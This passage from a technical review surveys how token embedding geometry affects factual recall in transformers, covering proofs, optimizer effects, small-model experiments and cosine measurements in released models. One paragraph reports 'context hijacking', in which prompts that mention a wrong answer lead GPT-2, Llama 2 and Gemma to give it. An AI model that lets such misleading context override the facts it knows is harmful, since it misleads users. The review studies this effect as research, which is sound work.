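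They illustrate it with 16 subjects and 4 relations, each with 8 possible answers. The loss starts at $\ln 32 = 3.47$, the loss from guessing among all 32 answers. It then levels off at $\ln 8 = 2.08$, where the model uses the relation but not the subject, and finally goes to zero. The theorem requires at least $8R\sqrt{2D}$ subjects, where $R$ is the number of relations and $D$ is the number of answers per relation. That is 128 here, eight times the number in the experiment, so the stage occurs well outside the range the proof covers.

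The same figure has a second panel for a model with softmax attention and random, fixed embeddings. This model also learns to give answers of the right type while its total loss is still high. That is not surprising, because the order of learning comes from how often each token occurs, which small random overlaps don't change. The comparison is less informative about how long this stage lasts, because it changes the attention and the embeddings together and so doesn't separate their effects.

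### Reducing the matrices to eight numbers

*Muon Learns Facts Better* studies how long the stage lasts. Muon is an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into weight updates. It orthogonalizes each update matrix by setting all the nonzero singular values to 1. This is unrelated to whether the embeddings are orthogonal. The paper keeps the linear attention and orthonormal embeddings of Nichani and colleagues but gives each subject-relation pair its own answer, so there are $SR$ answers, all equally common.

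The task then treats all subjects alike and all relations alike, and the weights can have the same symmetry. One number, $\beta_S$, is the attention score of every subject, and another, $\alpha_S$, sets how strongly each subject votes for its $R$ possible answers. Relations have their own $\beta_R$ and $\alpha_R$. Four more numbers describe noise tokens and votes that favour all answers equally, and they have no effect on the prediction. The other four matter only through two products, $k_S=\alpha_S\beta_S/\sqrt{R}$ for subjects and $k_R=\alpha_R\beta_R/\sqrt{S}$ for relations. The probability of the right answer is

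$$\frac{e^{k_S}}{e^{k_S}+S-1}\cdot\frac{e^{k_R}}{e^{k_R}+R-1}.$$

With 64 subjects and 16 relations, $k_S$ and $k_R$ start near zero and the probability is $1/1{,}024$. Once the model has learned the relations but not the subjects, the second factor is close to 1 and the probability is $1/64$.

The proof first uses orthogonality where the head combines the tokens of the prompt. Linear attention computes inner products between tokens, and each token contributes exactly its own score only if the products between different tokens are zero. Orthogonality matters more for the gradient. Averaged over all examples, the gradient must have the same symmetric form as the weights, or training would move the weights outside the small family of matrices that the eight numbers describe. The paper's derivation uses orthonormality throughout to show that the gradient keeps this form. If France's embedding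 overlapped more with Spain's than with Japan's, the three countries would receive different updates and would each need their own numbers.

Equal overlaps would not cause this problem. If the cosine between two different tokens depended only on their types, swapping two subjects along with their answers would still leave the task unchanged, so symmetric weights would stay symmetric. The formulas would be longer, but a small set of numbers would still be enough. The paper proves only the orthonormal case, but this reduction seems compatible with the shared directions of Goyal and colleagues. Random embeddings don't allow it exactly, because their overlaps differ from pair to pair.

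Under gradient flow, the model takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn the subjects as the relations, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 64 subjects and 16 relations, this factor is 2. An idealized version of Muon brings the ratio close to 1 because it orthogonalizes the update of $W_{OV}$, which keeps the more frequent relation tokens from dominating it.

The paper also shows that the choice of orthonormal embeddings can affect training. Under gradient flow, all orthonormal embeddings give the same training run up to a rotation, so a proof can simply use one-hot vectors. This is not true for Adam, a standard optimizer for language models. The paper models Adam as an update that keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and these signs depend on the coordinate axes. It compares one-hot vectors with Hadamard vectors, which are also orthonormal but whose entries differ only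 in sign.

| Hadamard vectors for | Learning time of subjects relative to relations (sign-based Adam, up to logarithmic factors) | For $S=64$, $R=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| no tokens (all one-hot) | 1 | 1 |
| subjects and answers | $\sqrt{R}$ | 4 |
| relations and answers | $1/\sqrt{S}$ | 1/8 |

In the last case the model learns the subjects first, the reverse of the order in Nichani and colleagues' theorem. All three sets of embeddings are exactly orthogonal. So a proof about gradient flow doesn't establish how a model trained with Adam would learn, even when the model satisfies the orthogonality assumption.

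The paper also trains Pythia, a language model with 35 million parameters, on 8,192 fictional people with six attributes each. The model gave answers for the wrong person far more often than for the wrong attribute, whether the optimizer was plain gradient descent, Adam or Muon. With gradient descent, errors about the person barely fell before step 10,000, while with Muon they fell much earlier. After step 30,000, all three optimizers gave similar accuracy. The relation-first pattern therefore also appears in a language model trained on ordinary sentences. But because there are more than a thousand people for every attribute, the experiment tests only the order of learning, not the square-root formula.

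### Random embeddings and a limited number of examples

The proofs about training to zero loss assume unlimited examples and orthogonal embeddings. Vural and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their prompts contain $L$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$. One token carries an extra trigger vector, representing a mark that earlier layers of a larger model might have added. The right answer depends only on the marked token, and every token has its own answer. The model has to learn from $N$ examples both to attend to the trigger and to memorize $V$ token-answer pairs, with random embeddings in $d<V$ dimensions.

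Training consists of one step on the value matrix, one on the key-query matrix and another on the value matrix. The decisive question is whether the second step makes the head attend to the trigger. If it does, memorizing the pairs is comparatively easy. For a model without an MLP, the accuracy approaches 100% in a large vocabulary when

$$d^2 \;\gtrsim\; \max\!\left\{V,\; \frac{V^{2/3}\,L^{8/3}}{N^{4/3}}\right\},$$

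where $\gtrsim$ ignores logarithmic factors. The first term is the storage limit that Nichani and colleagues found. The second is the cost of finding the right token.

When the second term is the larger one, doubling the sequence length multiplies the required dimension by about 2.5, and doubling the number of examples divides it by about 1.6. Doubling the sequence length at a fixed dimension therefore requires four times as many examples. If $N$ is close to $V$, which is about the minimum for seeing every token, the second term is larger once $L$ exceeds $V^{5/8}$. For a vocabulary of 10,000, that is roughly 316 tokens, ignoring the constants and logarithms that the formula leaves out.

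Much of this disadvantage comes from the average of all the embeddings. At the start, the head attends equally to every token in the prompt, so its output is close to the average embedding of the vocabulary. In a finite sample, some answers occur slightly more often than others. In the first training step, the model therefore also learns to favour those answers in response to the average embedding, which is always present. In the second step, tokens gain or lose attention according to their overlap with this average.

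With one-hot embeddings, every token has the same overlap with the average embedding, and shifting all tokens' scores equally doesn't change the softmax. With random embeddings, the overlaps differ. For 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of one token with the sum of all embeddings is 1 plus a random error of about $\sqrt{V/d}=2.8$. Some tokens therefore attract attention in every prompt, whether or not they carry the trigger. Vural and colleagues suggest that subtracting the average from the embeddings might reduce this effect.

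An analysis with orthogonal embeddings would not have revealed the trade-off between dimensions and examples. Orthogonality requires $d \geq V$, and at $d = V$ the conditions of Vural and colleagues require no more examples than it takes to see every token about once, for any sequence length up to $V$. This is an inference from the formula, since the paper has no experiment with orthogonal embeddings. Assuming infinitely many examples would also have hidden the trade-off, even with random embeddings, because the second term disappears as $N$ grows.

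The experiments vary $V$ and $d$ and measure how fast the required $d^2$ grows with the vocabulary.

| Sequence length | Examples | Predicted growth of $d^2$ | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| about $\sqrt V$ | $V\log V$ | $V$ | close to $V$ |
| about $V$ | $V\log V$ | $V^2$ | $V^{2.02}$ |
| about $V$ | $V^{1.5}$ | about $V^{1.3}$ | $V^{1.42}$ |

In the second row the model needs about as many dimensions as it has tokens, so random embeddings have no storage advantage over one-hot ones. The exponents agree well with the theory, but Vural and colleagues fitted them at the smallest dimension that gave 10% to 15% accuracy. That is far above chance in a large vocabulary, but much lower than the near-perfect recall that the theorem describes.

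Adding an MLP lets the model store more with a smaller embedding, since the MLP's width can make up for the missing dimensions. Longer prompts still increase the number of parameters needed. With $d^2$ hidden units and about $V$ examples, prompts of length $V^{1/4}$ need a number of MLP parameters proportional to $V$, which is optimal. At length $V^{1/2}$, the formula gives about $V^{1.5}$ parameters, but raising the number of examples to $V^{1.5}$ brings the parameter count back to $V$. The measurements followed this pattern.

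Vural and colleagues also prove that methods using only noisy statistics of the head's outputs before training fail if $N$ is below about $V\min\{1, L/d^2\}$. This lower bound supports a link between the number of examples, the dimension and the sequence length that doesn't depend on their particular three steps. But the bound never exceeds $V$, and training needs about $V$ examples anyway to cover all the tokens, so the bound doesn't show that the much larger number in the main formula is necessary.

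Some of this extra dimension seems avoidable with longer training. In other experiments, Vural and colleagues trained the model without an MLP for 16 passes through the data, using Adam and layer normalization. After the first pass, the required dimension grew about as the theory predicts. After further passes, it came close to the storage limit, even for long prompts. More examples and shorter prompts helped throughout. The formula is best read as a description of early training, when interference between random embeddings has its largest effect.

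### What the proofs have in common

| Analysis | Embeddings | Training that the proof follows | More tokens than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | one-hot | single finetuning steps | no |
| Goyal and colleagues | shared and private directions | first finetuning steps | no |
| Nichani and colleagues, storage | random, fixed | none, or one step for a single matrix | yes |
| Nichani and colleagues, training | orthonormal | until the loss reaches zero | no |
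| *Muon Learns Facts Better* | orthonormal | until any chosen accuracy | no |
| Bietti and colleagues | random, fixed | a few steps | yes |
| Vural and colleagues | random, fixed | three steps | yes |

The proofs that follow a transformer's training to the end all use orthonormal embeddings, while those with random embeddings cover only the first few steps. Nichani and colleagues justify orthogonality by noting that earlier work on training dynamics commonly assumes it. That is a reason of convenience, and their own capacity theorem shows that the assumption reduces the number of facts a matrix can hold from roughly $d^2$ with random embeddings to at most $d$ in the model whose training they can follow completely.

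*Muon Learns Facts Better* describes two partial exceptions. Cabannes and colleagues studied interference in a single memory matrix. Kim and colleagues (2026) also studied a single matrix without attention, using random embeddings, and followed several steps by approximating the gradient. Neither study involves the problem that Vural and colleagues found, where interference in one matrix distorts the attention that another matrix is learning.

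All the proofs in the table use embeddings that training doesn't change. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether some choice of embeddings would store facts more efficiently than random ones. If such embeddings exist, a model that trains its embeddings together with its other weights might find them.

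## Embedding geometry in small transformers trained on facts

A model that trains its embeddings along with its other weights can store facts in the embedding table, and tokens with related facts may then have overlapping vectors.

### A subject's embedding as a list of its attributes

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) study a model that must learn $R$ relations for each of $N$ subjects. Each relation gives every subject a different answer, called an attribute, from a pool of $N$ attributes that all relations share. They first construct suitable weights by hand.

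Each attribute has a code of $6\log_2 N$ entries, each 1 or −1. A subject's embedding consists of $R$ blocks followed by a single zero, and block $\ell$ is the code of the subject's attribute for relation $\ell$. The embedding of relation $j$ is zero except in the last entry, which is $j$. The attention head adds the two embeddings, so the MLP receives the codes of all the subject's attributes and the number of the relation.

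The MLP then deletes every block except the one that the question asks for. For each entry $x$ in block $\ell$, it computes

$$[x-c]_+-[-x-c]_+,\qquad c=2\,|j-\ell|,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. In the block for relation $j$, $c$ is 0 and the result is $x$. In every other block $c$ is at least 2, so both brackets are negative and the result is 0. Adding up the blocks leaves the code of the right attribute, which has a larger inner product with itself than with any other code.

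A dimension that grows with the logarithm of the number of subjects is enough because the codes only have to be distinguishable. For 4,096 subjects, each code has 72 entries, so its inner product with itself is 72. If the signs are random, the chance that any two codes have an inner product above 54 is less than 4%. When no pair exceeds 54, the right answer leads by at least 18, even though the cosine between two codes may be as high as 0.75. Doubling the number of subjects adds only six entries to each code, whereas one-hot embeddings would need twice as many dimensions.

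The construction has about as many parameters as a design that stores the facts in the MLP, but most of its parameters are in the embedding table.

A small example shows how subjects come to overlap. Take two relations, birthplace and occupation, and shorten the codes to four entries:

- London $(1,1,1,1)$ and Paris $(1,-1,1,-1)$
- physicist $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and painter $(1,-1,-1,1)$

Ada is a physicist from London, Ben is a painter from London, and Cleo is a painter from Paris. Ada's embedding is $(1,1,1,1,\,1,1,-1,-1)$ and Ben's is $(1,1,1,1,\,1,-1,-1,1)$. Their inner product is 4 and each has squared length 8, so their cosine is ½. Ben's and Cleo's embeddings also have cosine ½, while those of Ada and Cleo, who share neither profession nor city, are orthogonal.

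The overlap between Ada's and Ben's embeddings is harmless because it represents a fact true of both. In a matrix of stored associations, the same overlap would mix Ben's occupation into the one retrieved for Ada.

The theorem assumes that every subject has a different birthplace, which excludes this example, but the construction works without that assumption. The main training experiments also used random one-to-one pairings, so they can show whether embeddings contain a subject's attributes, but not whether the embeddings of subjects that share an attribute move together.

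### What training finds

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on facts about 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations. The models had uniform attention, a two-layer MLP, and embeddings of 32 to 768 dimensions. In a control, they froze the input embeddings at their random starting values and trained everything else.

With trained embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall of all 16 relations, while the control needed 512. A second experiment used eight relations and varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768 to find the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy. With trained embeddings, each doubling of the subjects added roughly the same number of dimensions. With random embeddings and an MLP of fixed width, doubling the subjects roughly doubled the required dimension. When the MLP's width grew with the dimension, doubling the subjects multiplied the required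 dimension by about 1.4, in line with the $d^2$ storage limit for random embeddings.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran several tests to find where the trained models had stored the facts. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from subject embeddings to attribute embeddings and tested it on subjects left out of the fit. The map identified the attribute almost perfectly when the model had enough dimensions. In the control it did no better than chance, as expected, because the control's embeddings never received any information about the facts.

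They then used these maps to change single facts. They computed the smallest change to a subject's vector that would replace its attribute for one relation, and checked whether the model gave the new answer and kept its answers for the other relations. It did both reliably in all configurations with enough capacity. So the model uses the linear structure, which fitting the maps alone could not show.

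The most direct test froze the trained model and used a new set of invented facts. New subject embeddings were computed from the fitted maps, without further training, so that each subject's vector encoded its new attributes. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which an MLP that had memorised the old pairs could not have done. Accuracy in the control was near chance.

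When the embedding is too small, the errors also depend on how the model stores its facts. The table compares models of similar accuracy on 16 relations.

| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that give the same subject's answer to another relation | Errors that give a nearby subject's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% |
| random, fixed | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% |
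| trained | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% |
| random, fixed | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% |

If wrong answers were random, 0.37% of errors would fall in the fourth column and 0.24% in the last. With trained embeddings, interference therefore occurs mainly between facts about the same subject. The mistake in the earlier two-dimensional example, answering with Thailand's capital when asked for Vietnam's, is rare here, but the facts are random, so little would make one subject resemble another.

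Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, where many subjects share attributes. Linear maps from the embedding layer gave the right answer 71% of the time for subjects left out of the fit, compared with 52% for maps from the transformer layer's output. Some of this accuracy may come from predicting common answers, such as a frequent country of birth.

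To answer a chained question in one pass, such as who the mother of someone's wife is, the model needs an embedding that contains the result of every possible chain. With 16 relations and four steps, that is 65,536 codes per subject. The alternative is an MLP whose width grows with the total number of facts. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, it can look up that entity's embedding next, so each embedding needs only 16 codes. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, models with trained embeddings that wrote out the steps answered all chains of up to four relations almost perfectly. Models with random embeddings failed on almost everything except single-step questions with very few relations.

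### Relations between tokens that never occur together

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found that embeddings also reflect relations between tokens that, unlike a subject and its attribute, never appear together in the training data. Their data come from a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start at one root. The model memorises every link between neighbouring nodes, in both directions. On 75% of the paths, it is also trained to name the first node after the root when given the last node of the path.

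To see why orthogonal embeddings make this difficult, consider the paths root–$a_1$–$a_2$–$a_3$ and root–$b_1$–$b_2$–$b_3$, with orthonormal embeddings and a matrix $W$ that stores one outer product per link. Given $a_3$, the matrix returns its neighbour $a_2$. It scores $a_1$ and $b_1$ at exactly zero, and the embedding of $a_3$ is orthogonal to both. Applying $W$ a second time gives $a_1$ a positive score and leaves $b_1$ at zero, but reaching $a_1$ from the far end of a ten-link path takes nine applications. Since the model is trained only on the final answer, a partly correct chain of lookups does not lower the loss.

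Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that finding the whole chain should take time exponential in the path length, and models with frozen embeddings failed at the task. This suggests that training would be unlikely to find a solution that uses orthogonal embeddings, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

Models with trained embeddings reached up to 100% accuracy on paths they had never practised, in graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. They could do this because the first and last nodes of a path had more similar embeddings than nodes from different paths. The model only had to pick, from the first nodes, the one most similar to the node it was given. This similarity also appeared when the model trained only on individual links, so the second task did not cause it.

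Part of the explanation comes from the graph's adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 for every pair of neighbours. The entries of $A^\ell$ count the routes of $\ell$ steps between two nodes, and its eigenvalues are those of $A$ raised to the power $\ell$. If one eigenvalue of $A$ is twice as large as another, it is 64 times as large in $A^6$. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore describe which nodes are connected over long distances. In a simple two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training moved the embeddings towards these eigenvectors, even when there were more dimensions than nodes.

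It is still unclear why deeper models do the same. With frozen embeddings, the same architectures could store the small test graphs as a table of links. On such graphs, this table formed after two training steps, while the organised embeddings took about a hundred. On sparse graphs, the two forms of storage are similarly compact. A model may therefore not keep orthogonal embeddings even when it has enough dimensions for them.

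Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, report cases in which this organisation did not appear. They trained transformers to name a neighbour of each node in graphs of 60 nodes, and compared distances between the final-layer vectors with distances in the graph. All models had at least 99.9% accuracy. The rank correlation between the two kinds of distance was 0.63 for small-world graphs (which combine local links with random shortcuts), 0.33 for graphs in which every node has three links, and 0.04 for chains and cycles.

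For chains, the vectors look much like orthogonal ones. Reddy and colleagues divide the distance between each pair of vectors by the distance between their nodes in the graph, then divide the largest ratio by the smallest. For a chain of 60 nodes, the result would be 1 if the vectors were evenly spaced along a line in chain order, and 59 if they were all equally far apart, as orthogonal vectors of equal length are. The measured value was 64. The model had 128 dimensions, enough for 60 orthogonal vectors.

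The two studies measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Noroozizadeh and colleagues sometimes found a zigzag arrangement, in which neighbours are far apart and nodes two steps apart are close. They count this as organised storage, but a correlation with graph distance would not detect it. Reddy and colleagues attribute their result to symmetry. All nodes of a cycle are interchangeable, so the task hardly constrains their vectors' positions. Facts with little structure may therefore leave embeddings close to orthogonal, but real facts about countries and people are highly structured.

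### Tokens with common properties

*Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a task in which similarity between tokens is built into the data. There are $m$ hidden yes-or-no properties and one token for each combination of them, so there are $2^m$ tokens. Paris, for example, might be a capital and French. The model is given a list of tokens that tend to share many properties with a target token, and has to predict the target.

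Jiang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can solve this task with orthonormal embeddings. Attention averages the tokens in the prompt, and the value matrix maps each token to all those that differ from it in one property. The target gets the highest score because many tokens in the prompt differ from it in only one property. If the value matrix only copies its input and the embeddings are still orthonormal, the model makes mistakes. For example, when the prompt repeats a single token, the model predicts that token, which is never the target.

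With a copying value matrix, the similarities have to be encoded in the embeddings. Each property in which a candidate differs from a repeated prompt token divides its probability of being the target by a fixed factor. Because of the softmax, the inner product of the two embeddings has to fall by a fixed amount for each differing property. The same information can therefore be stored either in the value matrix, with orthogonal embeddings, or in the angles between embeddings.

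Trained models combined the two. When Jiang and colleagues replaced trained value matrices with the ones from their proof, accuracy hardly fell. With fewer dimensions than tokens, the models also had to train their embeddings to do well, and the average inner product of two different tokens $t$ and $t'$ was roughly

$$\phi(t)^\top\phi(t')\approx b-a\,D(t,t'),$$

where $D$ is the number of properties in which they differ and $a$ is positive. The inner product of a token with itself was larger than this line would predict, which corresponds to a private direction on top of the common properties.

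When embeddings had more dimensions than there were tokens, random frozen embeddings worked as well as trained ones. Jiang and colleagues infer that orthogonal embeddings adequately describe such wide models. Noroozizadeh and colleagues disagree, because training still organised the embeddings in their wide models. Both findings can hold, because a wide model can reach high accuracy without organised embeddings even if training organises embeddings that are not frozen.

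In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues also tested released language models. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with Paris, but answers Chicago if the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago. They call this context hijacking. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters made the same mistake when the prompt repeated that sentence several times. On CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 factual prompts, they added up to five copies of an instruction not to think of a particular wrong answer. With more copies, GPT-2, Gemma and Llama 2 more often ranked that answer above the right one.

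None of these prompts contains a claim that the wrong answer is true, so the models are reacting to the presence of a word rather than to the prompt's meaning. The one-layer model of Goyal and colleagues would react the same way, because its head copies any context token it attends to and cannot represent "not".

Hijacking also worked with related words, such as when the prompt contained "France" and the wrong answer was "French". Overlapping embeddings could explain this, because copying one word would raise the score of the other. A value matrix that maps "France" to "French" would have the same effect even if the embeddings were orthogonal, so the result is consistent with either geometry.

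### Features that occur together

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which have to reconstruct the features they compress, showed early on how feature directions depend on which features occur together. When two features always occurred together, the network placed them at right angles if it had room, side by side if it had less, and in a single direction if it had less still. Features that never occurred together had opposite directions, because the network can set the resulting negative values to zero. In a ten-dimensional network with two groups of ten features, the features within each group were nearly orthogonal, and the overlaps were between the groups.

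In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with features that record which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. Overlap between feature vectors often helped reconstruction. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so when their vectors overlap, each helps reconstruct the other. The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, with neighbouring months close together and no two orthogonal.

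The overlaps depend on the size of the network and on weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Weight decay has this effect because 10,000 separate vectors of length 1 have a total squared length of 10,000, while a network that keeps only the 800 strongest patterns of co-occurrence needs a total of 800. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while Roman numerals still overlapped, so a single network can contain both arrangements.

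Correlations between inputs also make the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the cosines between the same pairs of features in separately trained networks. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it reports that the correlation between two networks' cosines was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 when correlations extended across all of them. The arrangement also depends on the training objective. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that a quadratic objective can favour one large group of overlapping features, whereas the networks of Elhage and colleagues form several small groups. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that, in toy models that use all their capacity, features separate into mutually orthogonal groups and overlap only within a group.

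Transformers can also learn to place groups of vectors in orthogonal subspaces. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10 in total. The models' internal vectors came to occupy about 10 dimensions, with a separate orthogonal subspace for each process, even in models wide enough for all 242. Within a subspace, the vectors for different states still overlapped.

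### Whether roles would get their own directions

None of these experiments trained a model on prompts with separate subject, relation and context tokens, so none measured the cosines that the finetuning proof depends on. Ravfogel and colleagues use the same tokens as both subjects and answers in their main experiments.

The results of Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with too few dimensions would put features that never occur together in opposite directions. The effect on the embeddings depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are the two roles, no token in the vocabulary of Goyal and colleagues has both, so $\theta_S$ and $\theta_C$ would point in opposite directions. Their cosine would be −1 instead of 0, which would double the initial shift of attention towards the context. If the features are individual tokens, two contexts never occur in the same prompt, so tokens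 within a role would tend to point in opposite directions. Over many tokens, the average within-role cosine would then be about zero, and an unseen context would gain almost nothing.

Jiang and colleagues' task is closer to language modelling, because its embeddings are trained for prediction. Suppose one of the $m$ properties is the token's role. Two tokens with different roles then differ in about one more property, on average, than two tokens with the same role, so their average inner product is lower by about $a$. If all embeddings have length 1, the quantity $w_C+w_S-2b$ from the finetuning calculation, where $b$ is the between-role cosine, becomes about $2a$. This is positive, as the proof requires, but only under the assumption that the role helps predict the target. In real text, many tokens, such as Paris in the earlier example, have no fixed role.

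## Token embeddings measured in released language models

The experiments on small transformers leave open whether tokens with the same role share a direction. Anyone can download a released model's embedding table and compute the cosines between token embeddings without running the model on any text.

A language model has an input table, which supplies the vector for each token in the prompt, and an output table (the unembedding matrix, or language model head), whose rows are used to score candidates for the next token. Some models use one table for both, which is called weight tying. The one-layer model of Goyal and colleagues is tied, because it scores an answer with the same embedding used for that answer in the prompt. In a model with separate tables, the attention part of their proof concerns the input table, but the answer scores also depend on the output table.

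### Input tables, output tables and later layers

The input and output tables can have quite different geometries. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared a tied and an untied training run of the language model OLMo-1B. In the untied run, a token's input and output vectors had an average cosine of 0.01, which rose to only 0.57 after the best linear map from one table to the other. After the same kind of fitting, the tied run's table resembled the untied output table (0.72) more than the untied input table (0.53). One reason is that the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient to the shared table in the first 1,000 training steps.

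In the untied run, the input vectors also moved less than the output vectors. After 20,000 steps, their average cosine with their random starting values was still 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors. Since random vectors are nearly orthogonal, input vectors that change this little should stay nearly orthogonal too. Separate input and output tables are now more common in models with several billion parameters.

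Many studies of anisotropy, including Ethayarajh's well-known 2019 study of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, instead measure the vectors in later layers, which depend on the surrounding text. These vectors can differ sharply from those in the embedding table. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) compared words taken from sentences and found that the average cosine similarity jumped at the second layer and then fell in every Llama model it tested. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model whose embedding table placed "nation" near "Nation", "world" and "population". Two layers later, the neighbours of "nation" included "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks".

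Cosines in later layers can also depend on very few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel called these coordinates rogue dimensions in 2021, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes how they obscure the information in the other coordinates. If two vectors both have the value 50 in one coordinate and unrelated entries of size 1 in the other 767, their cosine is about 0.77.

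### The common mean vector

Mu and Viswanath observed in 2018 that word embeddings share a large mean vector and a few dominant directions that mostly encode word frequency. Removing both improved the embeddings' performance on other tasks. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described a similar problem in text generation models and called it representation degeneration.

In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) computed the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in 13 older models, and Shravan reports the average cosine for six models from 2024 and 2025. The last column of the table gives $1/\sqrt d$, the typical size of the cosine between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions. The average cosine over all pairs of random embeddings would be close to zero.

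| Model | Tokens | Dimensions | Average cosine | Typical size for one random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 768 | 0.27 | 0.036 |
| GPT-2 medium | 50,257 | 1,024 | 0.31 | 0.031 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 49,152 | 576 | 0.45 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 262,144 | 1,152 | 0.06 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 128,256 | 2,048 | 0.13 | 0.022 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 2,880 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-32B | 151,936 | 5,120 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
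| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,280 | 7,168 | 0.01 | 0.012 |

The average is positive in every model but varies widely. Luisto found 0.02 in RoBERTa-base, 0.32 in RoBERTa-large, a larger version of the same model, and 0.53 in DistilBERT. The two lowest values in the table belong to the widest models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which both have separate input and output tables. Low values are expected in these models because untied input vectors move slowly, but the models' greater width could also explain them.

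Shravan attributes SmolLM2's high cosine to its small size and limited training. The training explanation is doubtful, because the paper lists two trillion training tokens for both SmolLM2 and Gemma-3-1B, and Gemma's cosine is only 0.06. Shravan also singles out GPT-OSS-120B because its mean vector has length 22, about 60 times that of Llama-3.2-1B. But scaling up all of a model's embeddings would lengthen the mean vector without changing the cosine. Measured by cosine, Llama-3.2-1B has the stronger common mean.

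For vectors of length 1, the average cosine is the squared length of their mean, so GPT-2's mean vector has length 0.52 and DeepSeek-V3's has length 0.1. The mean vector cancels between context and subject in the finetuning proof, but it reduces the right answer's lead in the value matrix. That lead would fall from 1 to 0.53 with GPT-2's average cosine and to 0.98 with DeepSeek-V3's.

The mean vector shared by GPT-2's token embeddings explains only part of their structure. If every embedding contained this common vector to the same extent and was otherwise random, the cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.026. Luisto measured 0.054, as expected if the rest of each vector occupied about 185 dimensions instead of 768. Some of the excess may come from tokens that contain more or less of the common vector. Biś and colleagues concluded in 2021 that embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic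 once the mean is subtracted. That may fairly describe their overall shape, but the remaining overlaps are about twice as large as random ones.

### How the optimizer moves the mean

Much of the common mean seems to be a side effect of the Adam optimizer. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive this from the gradient of the output table. Let $e_i$ be the row for token $i$, $h$ the model's final internal vector, $p_i$ the predicted probability and $t$ the right next token. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the row by

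$$\Delta e_i=\eta\,(\delta_{it}-p_i)\,h,$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. The probabilities add up to 1, so the changes add up to zero and the mean row never moves.

Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and for a token's row this average is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. Suppose the right token has probability 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.25 each. With a learning rate of 1, the plain gradient descent steps are $0.5h$, $-0.25h$ and $-0.25h$, which cancel. If one of the wrong tokens is 100 times rarer than the other two, Adam makes its step ten times larger relative to theirs. The steps then sum to $-2.25h$, so the mean embedding moves.

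Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models with 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters. With standard Adam, the mean vector was 40% to 82% as long as the average row. When they modified Adam to give all tokens the same scaling, this fell to between 1% and 14%. In the largest run, the loss was 2.131 with standard Adam and 2.129 with the modified version, so predicting text evidently didn't require the common vector. The derivation covers output tables and tied tables. It doesn't apply to a separate input table, which fits the low cosines of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.

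Researchers disagree about whether the common mean is harmful. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) cites studies that link anisotropy to poor performance in small models, and others that found no significant gain from removing it.

### Overlaps that follow token frequency

Frequency affects the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. With standard Adam, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found a correlation of −0.41 to −0.66 between a token's frequency and the length of its vector. Lopardo and colleagues found that early in OLMo-1B's training, vector length in the output table increased up to about 10,000 occurrences of a token and then decreased. In the separate input table, nearly all lengths were still between 0.8 and 1.0.

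In the proofs, all embeddings have length 1. This assumption is fairly mild for tokens in the prompt, because current transformers rescale each vector before attention. But the length of an output vector directly multiplies the score of its token.

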